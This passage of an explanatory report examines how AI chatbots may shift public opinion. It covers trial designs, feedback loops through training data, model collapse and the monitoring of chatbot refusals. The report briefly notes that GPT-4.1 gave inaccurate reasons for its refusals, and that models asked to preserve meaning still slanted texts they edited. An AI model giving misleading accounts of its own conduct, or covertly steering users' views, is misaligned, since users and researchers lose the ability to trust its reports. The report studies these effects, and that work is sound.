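The result applies only to people whose use depends on the offer. It doesn't cover Grok's most loyal users, who would use it anyway, or people who would refuse any chatbot. The second group is large, since roughly seven in ten American non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. The method also needs about 245,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.4-point difference when support is near 50 percent. If everyone followed their assignment, 2,450 per group would be enough to detect the four-point effect.

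### Recording what people would have chosen

Another kind of trial measures self-selection as well as removing it. Researchers randomly assign people to chatbot A, chatbot B, or a group that chooses between them. Suppose 40 percent of the group with a choice pick A. Afterwards, support for a basic income is 30 percent among those who chose A and 55 percent among those who chose B, compared with 42 percent among those assigned to A and 46 percent among those assigned to B.

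Random assignment means that about 40 percent of the people assigned to A would have chosen it anyway, and their support should also be about 30 percent. The rest of that group must average (42 − 0.4 × 30) / 0.6, or 50 percent, to produce the overall figure. The same reasoning fills in the rest of the table:

| Support for a basic income | Would choose A | Would choose B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
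| Uses A | 30% | 50% | 42% |
| Uses B | 32.5% | 55% | 46% |
| Effect of A compared with B | −2.5 | −5 | −4 |

Support differs by 25 points between people who chose A and people who chose B, but using A instead of B lowers it by only 2.5 to 5 points, so most of the gap comes from self-selection. The effect is also smaller among people who would choose A, so the trial's overall average of four points would overstate A's influence on them.

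The calculation assumes that being free to choose a chatbot doesn't itself change how people respond, and that they would choose the same one outside the study. Researchers can relax the first assumption by asking everyone which chatbot they would prefer and then randomly assigning them one, but people may not choose the chatbot they say they prefer.

The two fact-checking experiments come close to this design. In one, 412 people used both the left-leaning and the right-leaning chatbot in random order. In the other, people chose which one to use. A correct verdict on a true headline raised trust in the headline by 0.93 points when researchers assigned the chatbot and by 1.09 when people chose it. A correct verdict on a false headline lowered trust by 0.78 points with an assigned chatbot and 0.85 with a chosen one. Whether a chatbot shared the user's politics made little difference in most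 cases, which suggests that self-selection may not greatly change the effect of a fact-check. But He and colleagues recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to choose or not, and they measured trust in headlines within a single session, not political opinions over months.

In a full version of this trial, both groups would still read the same search summaries and hear the same news. Against this shared background, the trial could show how much one chatbot changes opinion compared with another. That is the right comparison for judging rival chatbots, but it leaves out any influence that AI has already had on everyone.

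## When AI-influenced writing trains the next model

Chatbots change over several years because developers build each new version partly from what people write and which answers they prefer. Researchers who run a trial that assigns people to chatbots treat each chatbot as fixed. In the invented case, students copy the chatbot's favourable summaries of a basic income into essays, and bloggers repeat its arguments in their own words. The developer trains the next version on some of this text, and its summaries favour a basic income more strongly. If a journalist asks about the slant, the developer can truthfully reply that the chatbot reflects what people write.

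Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, describe the circulation of AI-influenced writing as a laundering of provenance, since readers can no longer tell that a phrase or argument came from a machine. They add that this circulation doesn't depend on retraining, because people read and reuse one another's AI-influenced text anyway, and that this reuse determines what future training collections will contain.

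### Who is following whom?

Suppose 43 percent of the public supports a basic income, and 43 percent of a chatbot's answers do too. Layoffs may have changed people's minds, and the chatbot may then have picked up the new view from their posts in its training text. Or the developer's rule may have made the chatbot favour a basic income, and its answers may then have changed public opinion. Either sequence could produce the same two figures, so the match between them doesn't show whether the public or the chatbot changed first.

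The order of events is limited evidence that a chatbot changed public opinion. A chatbot could favour a view before the polls move towards it without having influenced anyone, because people who write a lot online supply much of its training text and may change their minds earlier than everyone else.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested whether users' politics can change a model through their feedback. They trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on Pew surveys, 90 percent of it from Democrats for one copy and 90 percent from Republicans for the other. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The copies chose different answers on 12 to 41 percent of the questions, depending on the model family, and in every run the differences on average matched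 the politics of the feedback. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3 to 4 percent of the questions in the two families tested. A chatbot with mostly conservative users could therefore become more conservative through their feedback, and then influence them in turn.

AI-influenced writing may also affect the tools used to study it. Researchers often use language models to score text for slant, and a model trained on slanted text may score similar text as neutral. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue more generally that the systems researchers use to describe a culture now also influence it, which makes its future harder to predict.

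### A toy model of the loop

Let h be public support for a basic income and m the support expressed by the chatbot, both in percent. In each period, the public moves a fraction a of the way toward the chatbot. The chatbot is a mix of the public's view, with weight b, and the developer's choice v, with weight 1 − b:

m = b × h + (1 − b) × v

change in h = a × (m − h) = a × (1 − b) × (v − h).

Suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.9, so public opinion makes up nine tenths of the chatbot's position. The public closes 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent, of its gap to v in each period. If support starts at 40 percent and the developer's choice is 60 percent, support rises by 0.1 points in the first period. It takes 138 periods to reach 50 percent, which is eleven and a half years if a period is a month. But support keeps rising and eventually converges on 60 percent.

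An auditor would find little to object to during this shift, because the chatbot always seems to reflect public opinion closely. It is at 42 percent when the public is at 40, and at 51 when the public is at 50. Suppose the developer then drops its preference and sets b to 1. The chatbot now repeats the public's view exactly, and an auditor would find no slant. But support stays at 50 percent, ten points above where it would have been without the developer's earlier choice.

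This version leaves out everything else that affects opinion. People also lose jobs, pay taxes and hear about trials of a basic income. Let w be the level of support that these independent sources favour, and let them pull the public a fraction c of the way toward w in each period. In the long run, the developer's choice has a weight of

a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + c),

and w has the rest. With c at 0.05, the developer's share is 0.005/0.055, or about 9 percent. The table shows where support ends up if w is 40 and v is 60.

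| Independent pull c | Developer's long-run share | Final support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.0005 | 91% | 58.2% |
| 0.005 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 41.8% |

The developer's choice could therefore decide the outcome or hardly matter, depending on c, which nobody has measured and which may also change over time. Newspapers are one independent source, but local papers followed their readers when Fox News arrived. If half of w tracks public opinion, the effective pull falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the developer's share rises from 9 to 17 percent.

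### When AI edits the conversation

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, analyse a similar loop on a social network, where an AI system edits people's posts before others read them. They first gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics to edit and told them to preserve the meaning. The models still pushed the texts in consistent directions, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

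In their mathematical model, each person partly keeps an original opinion and partly adopts what others seem to think. The AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" whose own opinion never changes. Let s be people's stubbornness, the weight they give their original opinion, and let k be the share of a writer's opinion that survives an edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from a single round of edits multiplied by

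(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − k)).

Suppose average support is 40 percent, the AI pulls posts toward 60 percent, and k is 0.9. One round of edits shifts what people read by 2 points. The long-run shift in opinion is 3.8 points if s is 0.3, and 9.5 points if s is 0.1. In simulations on a real Twitter network, using edits to posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Stubbornness (s) plays the same role here as the independent pull c and is just as hard to measure over years.

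Tsirtsis and colleagues also traced one slant to an instruction in Grok's prompt. X offers a button that has Grok explain a post, and the company publishes the prompt it uses. The researchers ran that prompt on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives", the gap shrank by 20 points and was no longer statistically significant. This kind of test works while the slant is still in the prompt. If users repeat the explanations and a later model learns from their posts, removing the guideline will not remove the slant from that model.

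### A trust threshold for false beliefs

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* analyzes when such a loop could make a false belief permanent. In its model, one AI advises N − 1 people who are estimating the same unknown quantity, such as the effect of a basic income on employment. Each person keeps gathering noisy evidence and combines it with the AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate on theirs. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already reflects their earlier ones, so they count the same evidence twice.

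The result depends on two kinds of trust, where 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. Suppose the AI starts with one unit of confidence. It passes λ₂ units to each person, and each person passes λ₁ times that amount back, so the AI receives

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this is more than 1, old evidence gains weight each time it goes around, and new evidence can never outweigh it. The study proves that the group then almost certainly never settles on the truth. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in.

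Whether a chatbot with 500 million users passes this threshold depends on how much weight it gives each of them. If it averages their views, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, meaning people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. According to the study, people also tend to discount each person's opinion more as a group grows.

The model doesn't include a developer with its own preferences. Which false belief takes hold depends on early errors in the evidence, so a society could lock in a belief that no company chose. The model also suits questions with a true answer better than questions such as whether a basic income is fair.

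### What happened when ChatGPT's versions changed

The same study looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends and broad themes near the trunk. They measured diversity by the typical size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

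If new versions learn from people whom earlier versions influenced, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. The researchers tested this with a regression kink design, a method for detecting a sudden change in a trend's slope. They fitted one curve to the data before each switch to a new version and another to the data after it, then compared the slopes at the switch. If diversity went from falling by 0.001 a month to falling by 0.003, the kink would be 0.002. Most other influences, such as a shift in who uses the site, should change the slope gradually rather than on the day of the switch.

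The diversity of value-laden concepts in users' messages turned downward at all three version switches. Other measures were less consistent. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six analyses found a statistically significant downturn, and one pointed upward. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

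The researchers call this "early-stage evidence", partly because the method gives weaker evidence when applied to dates. Economists often apply it to rules such as an unemployment benefit that rises with past earnings up to a cap. People just below and just above the cap live through the same events, so those events can't explain a kink at the cap. But everyone passes the date of a version switch together, so anything else that changed around that time could have caused the kink. The researchers say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

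Even if the new version certainly caused a kink, that would not prove there is a loop. A new version may handle some tasks better and others worse, and users may change what they ask for. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the new version narrowed people's ideas because it had learned from text or ratings that the old one had influenced. They can't show this with WildChat, because it has no information about what OpenAI trained on.

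### Less variety without a new direction

A feedback loop can make people or models more alike without moving them toward a developer's values. The clearest case is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train models on earlier models' output. Druck and Smith (2026) explain it with a die in *RAG Collapse*. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls. The die can never land on 2 again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one number about 73 percent of the time, so the first round will probably eliminate a number at random.

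Rare patterns disappear first, while average performance still looks stable, according to *Context Collapse* (2026). For example, an unusual argument for a basic income, such as that it could be funded by a land tax, could vanish from a model's answers while their overall support for a basic income stayed the same.

How much variety a model loses depends on how much of its training text is synthetic. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained chains of 20 small models, each on a mix of human posts and posts by earlier models in the chain. With a large set of tweets, the models lost hardly any variety when a sixteenth of the newly added text was synthetic. The losses grew as that share rose, then levelled off once about half the new text was synthetic. Models trained on some other collections of text lost much less.

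Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 and up to 24 percent of corporate press release text. Those shares fall in the range where Kovač and colleagues saw losses. But a person who polishes an abstract with a chatbot still supplies most of its content, and training data also includes decades of older text.

The same chains changed politically. Kovač and colleagues started with tweets by US senators, in five mixes from all right-wing to all left-wing. Strong leans in either direction weakened, a moderate left-wing lean strengthened, and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. This pattern would fit a pull toward a single point somewhat left of centre. That pull may come from the base models, since the researchers began each generation with a fresh one. The final slant differed from that of the human text,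 and nobody in the experiment had chosen it.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse what happens to writers' styles. Suppose one writer likes to open 10 percent of sentences with a linking word such as "moreover", and another 30 percent. The model starts at 60 percent, and both writers settle halfway between their preferred style and the model's. Their equations then give these long-run results:

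| Kind of model | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Shared, never retrained | 35% | 45% | 10 points |
| Shared, retrained on both writers | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Personal, learning two thirds from its own user | 12.5% | 27.5% | 15 points |

The shared model halves the gap between the writers whether or not the developer retrains it. Retraining changes where the writers end up, because the model gradually moves from 60 percent to the writers' own average of 20 percent, so the developer's original style has no lasting effect. In the toy model of public opinion, the developer's choice persisted because every new version included it again. A developer that trains each version on the same written principles is therefore more likely to have a lasting influence than one that sets a style once and then lets the model learn from users.

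The exact match between the two shared models depends on both writers conforming equally. The analysis also concerns style, and its simulations use invented writers, though the study of podcasts showed that people do pick up a chatbot's words. Thejaswi and colleagues add that users share responsibility for the loss of variety. Each writer gains from sounding clear and polished, but the loss of contrast partly harms other writers, so people may conform more than is good for the group.

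### Drift toward a developer's values

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop in which the developer's preferences take priority over the public's. In each round, the developer selects which of a model's outputs to train on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share, which go into the next training set. If some outputs are favourites of both the developer and the public, only those survive. Otherwise, only the developer's favourites survive, and the public influences which of them remain. For example, if the developer favours balanced summaries of a basic income and the public favours one-sided ones, the surviving summaries will be the balanced ones that the public likes most.

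The proof assumes that synthetic text eventually makes up almost all the training data. It also assumes that the public's preferences never change, so it shows how a developer's values could take over a model, but not how they could take over public opinion.

Even a slant in the model becomes harder to trace when several companies are involved. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's output. When people select more of one model's outputs to suit its users, either model can end up serving its own users worse. A slant in one company's chatbot may therefore result from a choice its rival made.

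### The same loop through web search

Training a new model takes months, but a chatbot that searches the web can find a page on the day it is published. Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite, simulated this kind of search with AI-written articles, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model answered a question using real web pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into new articles. The researchers replaced some of the original pages with these articles, or added the articles to the collection the model searched, and repeated the process.

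In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22 to 89 percent. Replacing a single page could be enough to start this convergence, since models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. When the researchers repeated one question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, different names remained in different runs, so the answer depended partly on chance.

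The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the process, because they added no new human-written pages as they ran, and two of the three designs guaranteed that the model would read its own articles. They still show that AI systems could spread the framing of a source they cite, such as Grokipedia, without being retrained.

### What can weaken the loop

Developers can filter AI-generated text out of their training data. Filtering helps against model collapse, but it can't remove a sentence that a person wrote after a chatbot persuaded them. In the toy model, even a perfect filter would change nothing, because h has already moved.

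Adding fresh human text has a similar limit. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes evidence that models stay stable if developers keep adding real data and keep its share high enough. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for two interacting models, but they assume the real data always come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if the people writing the new text have been using chatbots for years. People can still help preserve variety by taking part. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems revising stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

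A developer can also combine feedback from different groups of users. When Törnberg and colleagues trained both copies of a small model on the same mix of opinions, the share of questions the copies disagreed on fell from 31.9 to 3.8 percent. Pooling feedback stops models from drifting apart with their audiences, but it also makes them more alike.

Archives from before ChatGPT's release contain none of its influence. If the toy chatbot took its 90 percent share from an archive in which support is 40 percent, instead of from current opinion, it would stay at 42. With no independent sources, the public would also end up at 42 instead of 60. But the chatbot would also fail to reflect real changes of mind. If a recession raised support to 55 percent, the chatbot would keep pulling people back toward 42.

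Some training signals don't come from human text. A developer can reward a model for code that runs or for a proof that a computer can check. New data from a trial of a basic income could correct a false belief about its effect on employment. Such signals are most useful where an answer can be right or wrong. No comparable test can show whether a basic income is fair, so developers have to rely on people's judgements, and earlier chatbots may have influenced some of those people.

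## Studies that could settle the disagreement

People who disagree about how much chatbots change opinion often accept the results of the same experiments, but expect different results from longer or larger ones. Researchers know how to design most of these studies, but running them would usually take a developer's cooperation, a very large budget or both.

| Dispute | Study that would help settle it |
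|---|---|
| Do ordinary rules change opinions in everyday use? | A trial that changes one rule and lets people use the chatbot as they like |
| Do small effects build up? | The same trial, kept running for a year or more |
| Do effects spread to people who don't use chatbots? | A trial that assigns whole towns, schools or workplaces |
| Would rival chatbots have had the same effect anyway? | A trial that changes the rule in one company's chatbot for some people and in several companies' chatbots for others |
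| Are people coming to think alike? | Any of these trials, with a final survey on how widely opinions are spread, answered without a chatbot |
| Do users follow the chatbot, or does it follow them? | Repeated surveys linked to dated chat logs and to records of what the model learned from |

The two sides would first have to agree on the smallest effect that matters. They might choose 0.034 SD, the estimate from the basic income experiment, or about one percentage point of support among a chatbot's users. If a trial could detect only effects above 0.2 SD and found nothing, neither side would have a reason to change its mind.

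### Changing one rule and nothing else

In the invented case, the most direct study would compare the developer's actual rule with the equal-space rule in ordinary use:

1. The developer freezes the model and writes two system prompts that differ only in the rule on contested policies.
2. Testers put thousands of questions to both versions and adjust the prompts until the answers match in length, tone and accuracy.
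3. Researchers survey volunteers about a basic income and a dozen other policies, so that nobody can guess the subject.
4. A computer randomly assigns each volunteer one of the versions, which replaces the chatbot in their usual account.
5. After several months of ordinary use, researchers survey everyone again, including people who stopped using the chatbot.

An experiment can easily change more than one thing by accident. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a survey. On the first day, the chatbot that received summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on, yet its users were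 0.35 SD less willing to take its advice than users of the chatbot that remembered nothing. The likely reason is that its prompt already contained instructions on how to tailor answers. If the researchers had measured only the final result, they could have mistaken an effect of those instructions for an effect of memory.

A developer can test several rules at once with a factorial design, which assigns each rule independently. Testing two rules, such as how to treat contested policies and how readily to agree with the user, takes four versions of the model. Everyone contributes to both comparisons, so the trial needs no more people than a trial of one rule. The developer can also see whether the rules interact, as the two changes did in the invented example of a flattering update. However, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same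 size.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial of this general kind with 600 to 900 people. One group would get no chatbot from the researchers, another would get an ordinary one, and a third would get the same model with instructions to present multiple perspectives, avoid affirming a single viewpoint, separate facts from values and flag uncertainty. The trial would measure the combined effect of these instructions. Even with 900 people, an effect would have to be about 0.23 SD, nearly seven times the agreed minimum, for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

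The proposal also warns that participants may use other AI tools. If people did half their chatting elsewhere and this halved the effect, researchers would need four times as many participants. Replacing the chatbot in people's usual accounts reduces this problem, but only the developer can do that.

A similar trial could test whether one company's slant makes a difference when its rivals share it. Researchers could build an app that offers three companies' models, then use system prompts to apply the equal-space rule to none, one or all three of them. If changing one model had no effect but changing all three lowered support by three points, that would be strong evidence of overdetermination. If changing one model had a third of the full effect, dividing responsibility equally would be much easier to defend.

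### Keeping the comparison going for a year

To find out whether small effects build up, the developer could keep a random holdout group on the old rule for a year or more. The developer should give this group the same new models and safety fixes as everyone else, so that only the rule differs. If the holdout group also kept the old model, the two groups would differ by every improvement made in the meantime, and people in the holdout group might leave for a better chatbot.

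In the earlier toy calculation, users kept 84, 95 or 99 percent of their accumulated shift each week. After eight weeks, the totals are about 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08 SD, and a study would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to tell the first two apart. After a year, the totals are about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.41 SD, and 2,000 people in each group would usually be enough to distinguish all three.

Surveys every three months would show whether the effect was still growing. At the end of the study, the developer could switch a random half of each group to the other rule. If the effect remained among people switched back to the old rule, that would be evidence of the same hysteresis researchers found when they switched X's feed algorithm on and off.

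A holdout can't detect effects that both versions share, so a developer that compared only two versions might wrongly conclude that its chatbot had no effect. In the Google DeepMind trial, people felt about 0.19 SD closer to the chatbot with each session, and the increase was about the same in all three groups. They also came to rate it more competent and useful. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure rather than personalisation. But their trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from taking part in a paid study and answering the same questions every day.

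Keeping people in the study is also difficult. In the five-day trial, about 10 percent of those who finished the first session did not complete the trial, with no clear difference between groups. The 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT lost more than 60 percent of its recruits. A year-long study would have to pay people to answer surveys even after they stopped using the chatbot, because leaving over its slant is one of the effects the study needs to measure.

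### Assigning whole towns, schools or workplaces

A trial of scattered individuals misses much of the influence that passes between people. Researchers can measure that influence by randomising in two stages. They first randomly assign each town a saturation level, the share of its chatbot users who will get the new rule, and then randomly choose those users.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of influence among friends, that the rule shifts people directly by 0.20 SD and that everyone also moves half as far as their friends do. If everyone uses the chatbot and all their friends live in the same town, these are the results:

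| Share with the new rule | People with the new rule | People with the old rule | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.25 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Half | 0.30 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.20 SD |
| All | 0.40 SD | – | 0.40 SD |

Within any mixed town, the two groups differ by 0.20 SD, which is only the direct effect. Researchers can measure the influence of friends by comparing people on the old rule across towns. These people move by 0.10 SD where half of their neighbours have the new rule and don't move at all where nobody has it. Comparing towns where everyone has the new rule with towns where nobody does gives the full effect of 0.40 SD.

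Schools and workplaces may be more practical to study than towns, because the institution often chooses the chatbot and can set its system prompt. But students and employees have friends elsewhere and may use another chatbot at home, which would make the measured effect smaller. No trial of this kind would capture a change in national newspapers, because they reach every town in the study.

### How many people these trials need

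For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.034 SD, n is about 13,600.

Assigning whole groups takes many more people, because those who live or work together tend to have similar views. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all variation in opinion that lies between groups. Even if it is only 0.02, a trial with groups of 500 needs

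1 + (500 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 11

times as many people, or about 149,000 for each rule. That is 298 groups per rule. Surveying more people in the same places hardly helps, and even with an unlimited number of people in each, the trial would still need 272 groups per rule. It is cheaper to survey fewer people in more places. With 50 people in each group, the researchers would need 538 groups per rule but only about 27,000 people.

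Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring opinions before the trial, because most of the variation in people's final answers comes from what they already thought. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is r, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². The table assumes that earlier answers predict group averages as well as they predict individual opinions.

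| Correlation with earlier answers | Assigning individuals, people per rule | Assigning groups of 500, people per rule | Groups per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 13,600 | 149,000 | 298 |
| 0.7 | 6,900 | 76,000 | 152 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 | 28,000 | 57 |

A correlation of 0.9 between earlier and later answers is ambitious but plausible over a few weeks. In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues had a margin of error of about 0.035 SD, compared with about 0.079 SD for groups of that size without any adjustment. One would expect this improvement if earlier answers explained about 80 percent of the variation in later ones. With the same adjustment, a study slightly more than twice as large would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD. Over a year or more, opinions drift for other reasons, so the correlation and the gain in precision would be smaller.

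Spillover could make group trials cheaper. If influence between friends doubled the total effect to 0.068 SD, the trial would need only a quarter as many groups.

### Linking conversations to surveys

Trials show what happens when a rule changes, but not how often people in the wider population encounter a subject or who brings it up. A panel could measure both. Researchers would recruit a representative sample, ask permission to see participants' chatbot conversations, and survey the same people every few months. They would then label each conversation by subject and by which way the chatbot's answers leaned.

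Researchers can find behaviour in chat logs that participants don't report in surveys. In the Google DeepMind trial, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations reported sharing no more about themselves than the other groups did. But Akbulut and colleagues also counted the personal details in participants' messages and found that the number rose faster in the memory group. The analysis was exploratory, and the average difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

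A panel alone can't remove self-selection. People may ask for favourable summaries of a basic income because their views are already changing. Researchers can use dated logs to check whether a person's own messages became more favourable before the chatbot's answers did. For stronger evidence, they could offer a free subscription to a randomly chosen part of the panel, or run the one-rule trial within it.

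Privacy limits what researchers can collect, so the proposed six-month trial would by default record the topics of conversations but not their content. Researchers would learn how often people discussed a basic income, but not whether the chatbot argued for it. A program on each participant's device could label the slant of the chatbot's replies and send only the label, though nobody could then check a doubtful label against the text.

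### Predicting later opinions from early ones

Even a one-year trial is too short to show what a chatbot does over a decade. Economists sometimes estimate long-term effects with a surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into a prediction of a later outcome.

Researchers would first use an older panel to learn which early answers predict support for a basic income three years later. Suppose that, among people with similar backgrounds and earlier views, each extra percentage point of support after eight weeks predicts 0.4 points after three years. Each extra point in the share who believe most economists favour the policy predicts another 0.2. The researchers then run a new eight-week trial, in which the developer's rule raises support by 1 point and the belief about economists by 4. The predicted effect after three years is

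0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 points.

The belief about economists contributes more than current support. This is plausible because beliefs about scientific agreement seemed to last longer than opinions in the side experiment on social media.

The prediction is correct only under strong assumptions. The trial must be properly randomised, and the rule must affect later support only through what the researchers measured at eight weeks. If the rule also adds 0.8 points in the second year because users persuade their friends, the true effect is 2.0 points, and the researchers could not detect the error from the eight-week data.

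The relationship between early and late answers must also be the same in the panel and the trial. In the older panel, people who thought economists favoured a basic income may have come to support it later because they read more about the policy. A chatbot that changed only people's belief about economists might have no lasting effect through that belief, in which case the prediction should be 0.4 points instead of 1.2.

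The prediction also covers only eight weeks of exposure. People who keep using the chatbot for three years will receive many more favourable answers, and the early measures can't include the effect of those. Researchers could test the method with a year-long holdout by calculating the index after eight weeks and comparing its prediction with the actual result at twelve months. Success with one rule would make the method more credible for similar rules than for a different kind of influence.

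### Recording answers as they appear

All these designs require a record of the chatbot's behaviour. If a developer changed the model halfway through a year-long study, researchers would need to know when and how the answers changed. Metaxa and Engler argue that occasional audits can't provide this, because each describes a model on a single date. They want researchers to put the same questions to many models every day or week, as other fields do to track employment or education. They also point out that companies build models into larger systems with their own filters, so the same model can behave differently in two products.

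In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe their system, AI Watchman. They chose 421 social topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list, and collected 3,121 related Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of each page and counts how often they refuse. Since the text is fixed, a change in refusals can't come from a change in the question.

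Refusals were rare overall, ranging from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, but the rates for some topics changed quickly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent a week later. These percentages can make a small change look large, because GPT-5's increase came from just two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

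Models also vary their answers at random, so the team sent GPT-4.1 some of the requests 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. At that rate, a single check would miss the refusal one time in four. The team made these repeated requests after the apparent rise in refusals and had no earlier set for comparison. Dai and colleagues conclude only that refusals about abortion probably increased.

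Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a page half the time, 20 repeats still give an estimated refusal rate with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, though averaging over many pages reduces it. Asking about all 3,121 pages 20 times every two weeks would take about 1.6 million requests a year for each model. Metaxa and Engler therefore ask companies for cheaper access, and funders for shared monitoring systems. They also want lawmakers to protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they monitor.

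### From a changed answer to a decision

A monitoring record can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not why. The increase in refusals about abortion coincided with the debate over the Texas bill on abortion medication, and the increase in refusals about Israel coincided with negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza. OpenAI announced no change of policy on abortion, and Dai and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about the cause. Staff might have responded to the news, or they might have updated a general filter for medical instructions that happened to affect pages about abortion.

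The models' own explanations are little help. GPT-4.1 attributed about 70 percent of its refusals to the length of the text. It gave this reason for refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet the dataset contains more than 380 cases in which it repeated a longer page. The differences between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also show that a change in one model needn't reflect a company-wide policy.

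To identify the decision, researchers would need the company's dated record of changes to training, prompts and filters, including who approved them and why. To estimate its effect on opinion, they would also need to know who received the changed answers and what those people believed before and afterwards. AI Watchman can't provide this evidence because it prompts models to repeat encyclopedia text through a developer's interface, which few ordinary users do. It also counts refusals, so it would miss a model that answered every question with a slant.

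### What outsiders can get access to

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from very large online services. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these services on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

Article 40(12) of the law gives access to data that is already public on a service's interface, which is of limited use for studying private conversations. Article 40(4) lets approved academic researchers request data that isn't public. Ohme and Seiling (2026) note in *Finally, Access* that this data can include exposure logs, which record what users saw. For a chatbot, such logs could show how often people received a particular kind of answer.

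It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but nobody has tested that argument. Services with fewer than 45 million users in the EU fall below the threshold for designation.

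Access to private data has also been slow in practice. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025 (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). One of the first requests came from AlgorithmWatch, which asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search instead of stopping at the AI summary. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, some of them about AI features (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). The regulators had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

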